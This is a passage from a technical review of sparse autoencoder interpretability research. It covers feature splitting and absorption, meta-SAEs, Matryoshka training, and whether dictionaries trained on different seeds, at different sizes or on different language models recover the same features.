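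The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete. This is only weak evidence against a canonical list, because if the list had 100,000 features, we would expect a dictionary of 768 latents to miss most of them. But it does count against the idea that a small dictionary coarsely summarizes everything in a larger one. The error still fell from 1.21 to 1.14 in the last doubling of dictionary size, so there is also no sign of a size at which the list is complete.

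The 879 reconstruction latents are a bigger problem for the canonical view. They outnumber the smaller SAE's 768 latents, so some latents in the smaller SAE must have several counterparts, as feature splitting predicts. Other reconstruction latents resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". Retraining alone doesn't seem to explain the differences, because when the two SAEs were the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7.

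### Taking "Einstein" apart

If large dictionaries contain compounds, it should be possible to break them up. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of one GPT-2 SAE. It approximates each atom using an average of four directions from a set of 2,304, called meta-latents. They trained it with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents but lets the number vary between inputs. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the atoms.

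One latent in the large SAE represents Albert Einstein. Its atom decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The atom for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether these descriptions are informative, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, the descriptions of an atom's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent out of five. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. However, the four wrong options were random latents, so a single distinctive meta-latent may often have been enough to identify the right one.

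The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest atom from the ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. The large dictionary's atoms therefore resemble sums of the small dictionary's atoms.

It is less clear whether this refutes atomicity. The 55% is too high to be a coincidence. The best four of 2,304 random directions would capture about 5% of a random direction in 768 dimensions, although trained directions would do somewhat better. But atoms can share directions for different reasons. Suppose the model represents Einstein by adding "scientist", "German" and a direction specific to him, all perpendicular and equally strong. A meta-SAE that finds the first two explains two thirds of the atom's squared length. The atom is a compound, but the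 unexplained third is a real unit that the meta-SAE has missed.

Suppose instead that the model has one direction per scientist, and that any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The average of many such directions explains about half the squared length of each, even if the model never computes with "scientist" separately. A meta-SAE would extract a shared part in both cases. Distinguishing the two cases requires removing that part and checking whether the model's behavior changes. The meta-latents are no more certain to be indivisible than the original atoms, since researchers also chose their number and sparsity.

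*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) tried to make an SAE's atoms less decomposable by penalising those that a meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% and raised the squared error by 9.3%. This setting also separated "too" meaning "excessively" from "too" meaning "also", which the ordinary SAE had merged. A stronger penalty made the correlation worse than with no penalty. Levinson argues that it forced atoms apart even where their shared geometry reflected real structure in the data, and he concedes that "Einstein" may still deserve its own atom.

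### Splitting and absorption in a real model

Chanin and colleagues ran the kind of intervention needed to follow up the meta-SAE results, for one family of features: those representing the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations. When they compared the probes with the SAE latents that seemed to detect the same letters, no SAE matched the probes.

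Chanin and colleagues measured feature splitting by training classifiers that could use only k latents. If allowing one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted the feature as split. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, "starts with L" split into one latent for lowercase l and another for capital L, but a second latent barely helped for "starts with N". Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs. They don't consider splitting much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and together cover the general concept.

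Absorption leaves gaps in that coverage. In an SAE at layer 3, one latent detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of S. Deleting its contribution harmed the model's spelling of "short" far more than deleting any other latent's. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the atom, deleting the latent's contribution no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore uses the S component of the "short" latent to spell the word, so the latent is not atomic.

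The absorption rate measures how often this happens. Chanin and colleagues start with the words that the probe classifies correctly but all of the letter's latents miss. They count a word as absorbed if deleting one latent has a much larger effect than deleting any other, and that latent's atom points at least slightly along the probe direction. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more. The rate is probably too low, because it leaves out words for which several latents absorb the letter together or the letter's main latent still fires, but weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

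Stitching could miss absorption. In the toy version, the general latent keeps its atom and only its encoder changes, so two dictionaries can contain identical atoms for "starts with S" even though only one of the latents fires on "short". Matching atoms are therefore not enough to show that two latents are the same unit.

### Could the hierarchy be the canonical object?

A defender of canonical units can accept these results and argue that the features form a tree, with "punctuation" above "comma" and "full stop". Dictionaries of different sizes would then contain features from different levels of the tree, so they could differ without any of them being wrong. Supporting this view would require showing that different methods recover the same parents and children, and that the model uses both levels.

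Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for such trees in image representations, so their results bear on language models only indirectly. They linked a general latent to a specific one if the general one was usually active when the specific one was. An ordinary TopK SAE produced sensible groups from about a third of its latents, but few groups went deeper than two levels. Only 80 latents were at depth three or more, compared with 1,147 in an SAE with nested sparsity limits trained on the same embeddings. An SAE with a hierarchy built into its design produced child latents that were more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

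The size and depth of the graphs varied little between seeds, but graphs of the same size may contain different latents. Since the depth depends so much on the training method, these results don't point to a single tree. The odd grouping of swimming pools and billiards under "pool" does seem to come from the model itself, CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Grandien and colleagues also found a weaker kind of absorption, in which the parent still fires but becomes weaker as the child becomes stronger. Chanin and colleagues' rate would miss this kind.

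### Learning every level at once

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, train small and large dictionaries inside one another. The version that *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tests on Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 must reconstruct each activation on their own, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, as well as the full set. Apart from a term that keeps latents from falling permanently silent, the loss is the sum of the squared errors,

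L(x) = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²,

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest dictionary and x̂₅ uses all of it. If "starts with S" is among the early latents and "short" among the late ones, then "short" can't take over. The smaller dictionaries have to reconstruct the word without it, so the general latent has to fire.

| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
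| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Variance of atoms explained by a meta-SAE | 55% | 42% |

The first three rows compare SAEs with an average of 40 active latents, and the last row compares a separate pair with 36,864 latents each. The nested objective removes most of the measured absorption, with a small loss in accuracy. This is good evidence that ordinary training causes much of the problem.

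Nested training would support a canonical basis only if it determined the levels, but so far researchers choose them. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five increased absorption. Using ten reduced it slightly, but the reconstructions preserved less of the language model's performance. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. Grandien and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs were still prone to the weaker kind of absorption.

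The small inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE cause another distortion, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging and demonstrates with a one-latent SAE. In its example, feature A occurs on 25% of inputs, and feature B occurs on a fifth of those and nowhere else. The latent should ideally learn A alone. But the average activation when A is present is A + 0.2B, so a latent that includes some of B has a lower squared error. In the experiment, the latent's similarity to B was about a quarter of its similarity to A, and a higher sparsity penalty did not help. Hedging gets worse as dictionaries get narrower, whereas absorption gets worse as they get wider, so a Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging.

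### Are the dictionaries simply too small?

Hedging also supports a simpler reply, that existing dictionaries disagree because they are all shorter than the true list. The same paper tested this on Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs, training them further, and measuring how far the old atoms shifted along the new ones. The shift was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and shrank with size, but at 65,536 latents it was still above chance. Small dictionaries are therefore distorted in the way this reply predicts, but the reply also needs evidence that the units stabilize as dictionaries grow.

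Peng, Kleinberg and Garg provide the best evidence so far in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K atoms from a finite list that satisfies a condition like the restricted isometry property. They also assume that every set of K atoms occurs together with enough variety in their strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can reconstruct everything exactly with fewer than K active atoms, and a dictionary with fewer atoms in total must sometimes use at least 2K. The theorem doesn't cover the coloured shapes, because their strengths never vary.

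Their main result is that a dictionary that is too small should still approximately recover some of the true atoms, starting with the most common, if its sparsity is set suitably. A larger dictionary should recover more. A modified version of the result covers hierarchies and surprisingly implies that a general latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should come back once the dictionary is large enough for both the parent and its children.

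Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents at size 4K had matches in every larger SAE. This is compatible with Leask and colleagues' 657 novel latents out of 1,536, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still add many new ones. On three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes, although recovery of some parents got worse before it improved. If this pattern holds more widely, Chanin and colleagues may have found that absorption grows with width because both SAE sizes they compared for Gemma 2 2B, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, lie in the range where recovery of parents temporarily worsens.

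These results come from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so they don't cover the token-by-token activations that Leask's and Chanin's groups studied. It is also unclear whether the roughly 30% of latents without a match at every larger size are hedged mixtures, compounds or failures of training. A more direct test would be to train larger and larger ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, adjusting their sparsity as the theory requires, and see whether the "starts with S" latent begins to fire on "short" again.

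## Do two training runs on the same activations find the same features?

Dictionaries of different sizes must differ, because the smaller one has to omit something. A cleaner test is to train SAEs of the same size on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the seed, the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. If one dictionary is canonical and training reliably finds it, every seed should lead to the same atoms.

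### How to compare two dictionaries

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one run need not correspond to latent 17 in another. Researchers therefore pair atoms using the cosine similarity between every atom in one dictionary and every atom in the other. The simplest method pairs each atom with its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, which allows several atoms to share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. With either method, a pair counts as the same feature only if its similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.

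Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also require a shared latent to match on both its encoder weights and its atom, since these can diverge during training. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the atoms, and count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

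A small example shows how much the rule can matter. Run 1 has the atoms X1, X2 and X3, and run 2 has Y1, Y2 and Y3. X1 is 15 degrees from Y1, and X2 is 25 degrees from Y1 on the other side. X3 is 10 degrees from Y2, and all other pairs across the two runs are perpendicular.

| Cosine similarity | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

Every atom in run 1 has a close neighbor in run 2, so the nearest-neighbor overlap measured from run 1 is 100%. Measured from run 2, it is two thirds, because no atom in run 1 is close to Y3. One-to-one matching gives two thirds from either side. Y1 can have only one partner, and pairing it with X1 gives the higher total similarity, which leaves X2 with Y3. Now suppose the dictionaries stay the same but the encoder weights have the opposite arrangement, with X2 at 15 degrees from Y1 and X1 at 25 degrees.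 The encoder matching pairs Y1 with X2, so only X3 has the same partner in both matchings and counts as shared. The overlap falls to one third.

Some researchers report an average instead of a count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the mean similarity to the nearest neighbor, averaged over both directions, and the strict count that uses encoders and atoms. In the example, the mean is 0.80 and the strict count is 33%.

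On real dictionaries, the pairing rule matters much less. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same share of matches when they replaced the Hungarian algorithm with nearest neighbors. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules and found that they matched almost the same set of latents. The nearest-neighbor rule also takes far less time and memory. EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to run the Hungarian algorithm on SAEs with 131,000 latents.

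The threshold is more questionable. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and atom matchings disagree. It is also far above chance, since the nearest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15 to a given atom. But two atoms with a similarity of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length. Two atoms that both match a third at 0.7 can be perpendicular.

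### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Most matched pairs were either very similar or nearly unrelated. An earlier post by EleutherAI gives 53% for what appears to be the same comparison with the same matching rule, so the exact figure is less certain than the pattern. The share was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B.

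Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with wider dictionaries or more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. It was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. The earlier high figures came from smaller ReLU SAEs, which probably explains much of the gap between these results and the 94% that Leask and colleagues found on GPT-2.

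Absorption and disagreement between seeds are both more common in wider dictionaries. But sparser SAEs and SAEs trained for longer have more absorption and less disagreement, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause. They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the loss.

In a larger comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent in one SAE, they estimated the probability of it reappearing in another run as the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average probability was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

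An average of 0.75 means that two runs share about 75% of their latents. This is higher than the 30% for Llama, but the two studies used different SAEs and different matching rules. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only atoms, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree. The Llama dictionary was also eight times as wide, and it was trained on a feedforward layer instead of GPT-2's residual stream. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the difference.

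The looser rule probably isn't the whole explanation, because it can also produce low figures. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. At layer 7 of GPT-2, roughly half of the latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, with 65,536 latents, 32% were stable and 47% were unstable. The share of stable latents therefore depends heavily on the SAE's setting, even under the same rule.

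The type of SAE matters too, as their comparison on GPT-2 shows. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
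| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |

ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs even when the two explain about the same amount of variance, as the second and fourth rows show. Their latents aren't necessarily truer, because the runs may share a bias towards compounds such as "blue square". More training makes TopK SAEs more stable, but only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of their latents were still unstable, and that share had levelled off.

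### Which latents come back

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, so the deleted unstable latents should together have fired more often. Deleting the unstable latents still barely affected the reconstruction, while deleting the stable ones made it much worse. When they fed these reconstructions back into GPT-2, deleting stable latents also worsened its next-token predictions much more than deleting unstable ones.

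Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. Typical unstable latents fire on words that start with "Tor", or on words that start with "wa", "por" or "po". Typical stable latents fire on reflexive pronouns, or on "so as to" and similar phrases. Among latents with good automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified 100 latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

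Many latents with no match in the other run still have clear descriptions. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent from examples, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent fires. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, where 0.5 is chance. The latent assigned to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short pieces of longer words. Latents found in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a single run still misses some interpretable latents.

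However, a good description is weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the latents still got high description scores, but the stable group almost vanished. Stability therefore distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one here, though automatic descriptions may not.

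If unstable latents matter so little, a dictionary should work without most of them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary of the least reproducible atoms did worse than one trained for the same amount from random weights. But the further training shifted some atoms in the dictionary of reproducible atoms towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

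### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from one run. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents each on Pythia-70m and labeled a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out latents with a match in only one other run and latents that rarely fired.

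The best single predictor of stability was neighbor crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in its own dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time. Firing frequency orders such a pair correctly only 61% of the time. Six statistics together, including the latent's average strength and its contribution to reconstruction, reach 87%. A predictor trained on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on Pythia-160m as one trained on Pythia-160m's own latents. It transferred somewhat less well to GPT-2, and only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics.

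Lim and colleagues found that atoms in crowded regions were more likely to have a match in the other run than isolated atoms were. They had expected the opposite, because it seemed that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region left room for choice. Crowded atoms might match by luck, since the other dictionary has many atoms nearby, so they also compared when matched latents fire. The median correlation between partners was 0.90, and it was even higher in the most crowded regions. The correlation with the second-closest atom in the other run was at most 0.03. This suggests that matched latents respond to the same inputs, although it doesn't show that the model uses them in the same way.

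The number of active latents had an even larger effect. About 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active at once, 56% when 128 were, and only 3% when 256 were. More than two thirds of the latents in that last SAE never fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. In Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions, 256 is also the largest number of active atoms for which the spark condition can hold.

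Each of the three groups used the same training data order for all its runs, so their results show how much the starting weights matter. Runs that also differ in data order may share fewer features.

### Do different language models share a feature space?

If the features are properties of language or of the world, different models might share them. Comparing two models is harder than comparing two seeds, because the models' activations can have different numbers of dimensions and their directions don't automatically correspond. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore pairs latents that fire on the same tokens and tests whether their atoms are arranged the same way in both models.

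They used two measures to compare how the atoms are arranged in each model. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between all pairs of atoms in each model and compares the rankings. If three atoms in one model are at distances 3, 4 and 5 from each other, and the matched atoms in the other model are at 6, 8 and 10, the rankings agree perfectly. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the main directions of variation in each space and measures how well linear combinations of them correlate across the matched atoms. SVCCA is less strict because it ignores uneven stretching as well as rotation.

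For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. Some groups of related latents matched well. For example, 24 latents for emotions in two Pythia models had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. But the scores for country latents in two Gemma models did not differ significantly from those for shuffled pairs.

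These scores describe a selected minority of the latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation and similar tokens, pairs without a top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner, which usually left about 20% of the pairs. The results are good evidence that related models arrange some concepts in similar ways, up to a linear transformation. They don't show that the models have the same features, and the low RSA score suggests that even the distances between the selected atoms differ considerably.

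A more ambitious approach trains one SAE for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) does this for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and its own atoms, but latent 17, for example, is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. Half the time, training puts the models' latent values on a common scale, adds them up, and selects one set of active latents for all four models. The rest of the time, the set comes from one randomly chosen model. Each model's code must also reconstruct the activations of the other three.

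The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate SAEs. When latents were selected separately for each model, their correlations between models were 1.8 times as high as those between latents matched after training separate SAEs. New models could also be added without changing what the existing latents meant. Similarly, *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained an SAE on activations from four models, mapped into a common space. This SAE reconstructed a fifth model's activations in that space more accurately than those of the original four.

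This shows that one list can serve several models, but not that it is the only list. SharedSAE's training directly rewards agreement, so if each model has many nearly equally good dictionaries, training can select a set that happens to correspond. Three SharedSAE runs with different seeds explained almost exactly the same amount of variance, so they were equally good, but they may have learned different latents. The models also seem to use the shared latents differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each latent affects a model's output, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.48 between models.

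### Noise, a partial sample, or arbitrary axes?

Some latents that fail to reappear are probably noise, meaning accidents of training that correspond to nothing in the model, but the group as a whole has too much structure to be only noise. Noise would explain why these latents have little effect on predictions and why their descriptions are weak evidence that they correspond to anything. But if they were all noise, we would not expect them to consistently involve fragments of words, or expect training to move a good dictionary towards less reproducible directions.

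A second possibility is that each run finds part of a much longer list of real features. Every run would find the common features and fill its remaining latents with a different selection of rare ones. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, which makes this testable. If each latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in another run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight others. The observed share was about 35%, so some latents must be much more likely to reappear than others.

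A very long list of features could still explain this. If the runs fill some of their places at random from a list 20 times as long as the number of places, each feature in those places has a 5% chance of reappearing in any other run. About two thirds of those features would then be missing from all eight other runs. In Paulo and Belrose's results, the best-fitting curve for the share of unmatched latents leveled off above zero. That would mean some latents stay unmatched however many runs are added, but nine runs are too few to rule out a slow decline to zero.

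The effect of width counts more strongly against this reading. Larger dictionaries should cover more of the list and therefore agree more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agreed less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 8% to 5% at layer 7 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. A simple partial-sample account predicts the fall in GPT-2 but not the rise in Pythia-160M.

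On the third reading, the runs find the same subspaces but describe them with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues favor this explanation for many unstable latents. They measured how many dimensions the atoms occupy by their effective rank. To calculate it, take the singular values of the matrix of atoms, which measure how far the atoms spread along each of its main axes, and divide each by their sum to get p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

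effective rank = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)).

The individual unstable atoms differ between runs, but they come from a region that the runs share. Their effective rank, which measures how many axes they spread along, was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for stable atoms in samples of the same size. (Atoms that spread equally along ten axes and not at all along the others have an effective rank of 10.) The main axes of one run's unstable atoms also accounted well for the unstable atoms in other runs, and a classifier trained to recognize unstable atoms in one run worked about as well on another.

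However, that region's effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the few that one concept might need. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain 59% of an atom's squared length on average. The transfer test is therefore most informative when it uses only a few of the main axes, and even then it tests the unstable atoms as a whole, not small groups that might represent a single concept.

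Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example to show that arbitrary axes could produce such results. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 in the same plane, and trained TopK SAEs on sums of eight features. The 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run. The 20 features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces their latents occupied were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

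Rotated axes alone don't quite explain that result. If another run had 20 atoms scattered around the same plane, an atom would almost certainly have a match within 46 degrees, so the learned atoms must either bunch together or point partly out of the plane. Chance matches become rare in higher dimensions. Two random directions have a similarity of at least 0.7 about 15% of the time in three dimensions, but less than 1% of the time in ten. Arbitrary axes can therefore leave atoms unmatched if the shared subspaces have many dimensions compared with the number of atoms in them. This also fits the finding by Lim and colleagues that isolated atoms are the unstable ones.

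Lim and colleagues regard their correlations as evidence against arbitrary axes, since the matched latents fire on the same inputs. This shows that the matched latents are not just close by chance within a shared subspace, but it doesn't explain what the unmatched latents are. Paulo and Belrose mention one way arbitrary axes could arise. If the model represents a feature as a curve, different runs may approximate it with different straight directions.

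The word fragments suggest that the second and third readings may both be partly right. English has far more fragments than an SAE has latents available for them, so each run has to leave some out, as the partial-sample reading predicts. But a latent for "wa", "por" and "po" looks more like an arbitrary grouping than an entry from a list of real features. The directions for these fragments seem to lie in the same broad region, and another run could group them differently with almost the same error.

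## Can a better training method make the features reproducible?

Two training runs can disagree because the model has no single dictionary to find or because training fails to find it. Defenders of canonical features can point to several faults in the usual method. Its latents cannot be negative, so a two-sided feature needs two of them. One matrix multiplication may be too weak to find the best code, and researchers may stop training too early. Researchers can test this defence by repairing the faults and training on the same activations. If it is right, the runs should come close to full agreement.

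### High agreement under the right settings

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers can already achieve high agreement between runs and should report it for every SAE. They measure agreement with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which pairs the atoms of two runs one to one using the Hungarian algorithm and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. For example, three pairs with similarities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0 give a score of 0.65. Two dictionaries that differ only in the order, sign and length of their atoms score 1.

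The experiment used seven types of SAE, trained on 500 million tokens with several seeds for each type. The table gives the scores for six of them, including the gated SAE, which determines separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

| Type of SAE | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
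| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each type and kept the one with the highest agreement. For TopK on Pythia, that was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. About 83% of the matched pairs for this SAE had a similarity above 0.58, while the rest were further apart, some of them nearly perpendicular. Similarity averaged 0.51 for pairs that fired on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million and 0.96 for the most frequent pairs. An average score of 0.82 is therefore compatible with the stable majority and unstable minority that Gerasimov's group found on GPT-2.

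The high scores seem to reflect shared meaning. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of matched latents were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the closest pairs averaged 8.3 while the most distant averaged 1.7.

The ranking is harder to accept, because Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agree more than TopK SAEs, and so did Gerasimov's group. Dead latents may explain part of the conflict. On Pythia, the ReLU SAEs had many latents that almost never fired, and these lower an average taken over the whole dictionary. The runs were also short; Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens. Until someone separates these effects, it isn't clear which architecture is more reproducible.

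Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement from TopK SAEs. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem requires a dictionary whose spark is greater than 2k. Song and colleagues prove that a dictionary has this property if the SAE passes a round-trip test, in which decoding any code with at most k active latents and then encoding the result returns the original code.

No SAE with the usual encoder and more atoms than dimensions can pass that test exactly. When two latents are active together, the encoder must recover the strength of the first however strong the second is, so its weights for the first latent must be perpendicular to the second latent's atom. This must hold for every pair of latents, so no atom can be a weighted sum of the others, and the dictionary can have at most as many atoms as dimensions. The Pythia SAE has 21 times that many. The theorem may still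 hold approximately, but that would need a separate proof.

Their experiments on artificial data support the defence better. With 80 true features and an SAE of 160 latents, the learned atoms matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but atoms from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The SAE had room for several good approximations of each feature, and different runs kept different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Since nobody knows how many features a language model has, we should expect some disagreement between runs even if a canonical list exists.

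### The same atoms with different codes

PW-MCC compares only atoms, and two SAEs can share every atom but activate different ones for the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the sum of the first two atoms, and also about 2.24 times the sum of the other two. Both codes reconstruct it perfectly with two active latents, but they share none. One run could use the first pair throughout the plane and another the second, and an objective that only limits the number of active latents would not distinguish them.

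The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them. The proof uses an extreme dictionary whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. So Nelson and colleagues also measured the problem in trained SAEs. After matching the atoms of two runs, they divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents and k = 40, this overlap averaged 0.40, although the matched atoms had an average similarity of 0.81. At that overlap, the runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token.

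The restricted isometry property, under which no small set of atoms comes close to cancelling, would rule out such ambiguity, but it is infeasible to check for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore use an approximate version that covers only the combinations that occur, meaning the latents active on one input together with those active on another. For atoms of length 1, a simple measure of how far a set S falls short is

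R(S) = (sum of cos² over all ordered pairs of different atoms in S) / (number of atoms in S).

The measure is 0 when the atoms are perpendicular and 0.49 for two atoms with a similarity of 0.7. Because it takes little compute to estimate, it can serve as a penalty during training. The estimate saves time by using only the 2k largest encoder outputs for a single input, which tend to include the atoms most easily confused with the active ones.

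Their main theorem is that two SAEs must have nearly the same atoms and codes if both satisfy the approximate condition and reconstruct accurately, and if their latents occur in varied combinations and strengths. When Nelson and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. The corrected assumption requires the strengths in each set of k active latents to fill out a k-dimensional region, so it fails where k latents together encode fewer than k independent quantities. They consider such cases pathological, but how often these cases occur in language models is an empirical question.

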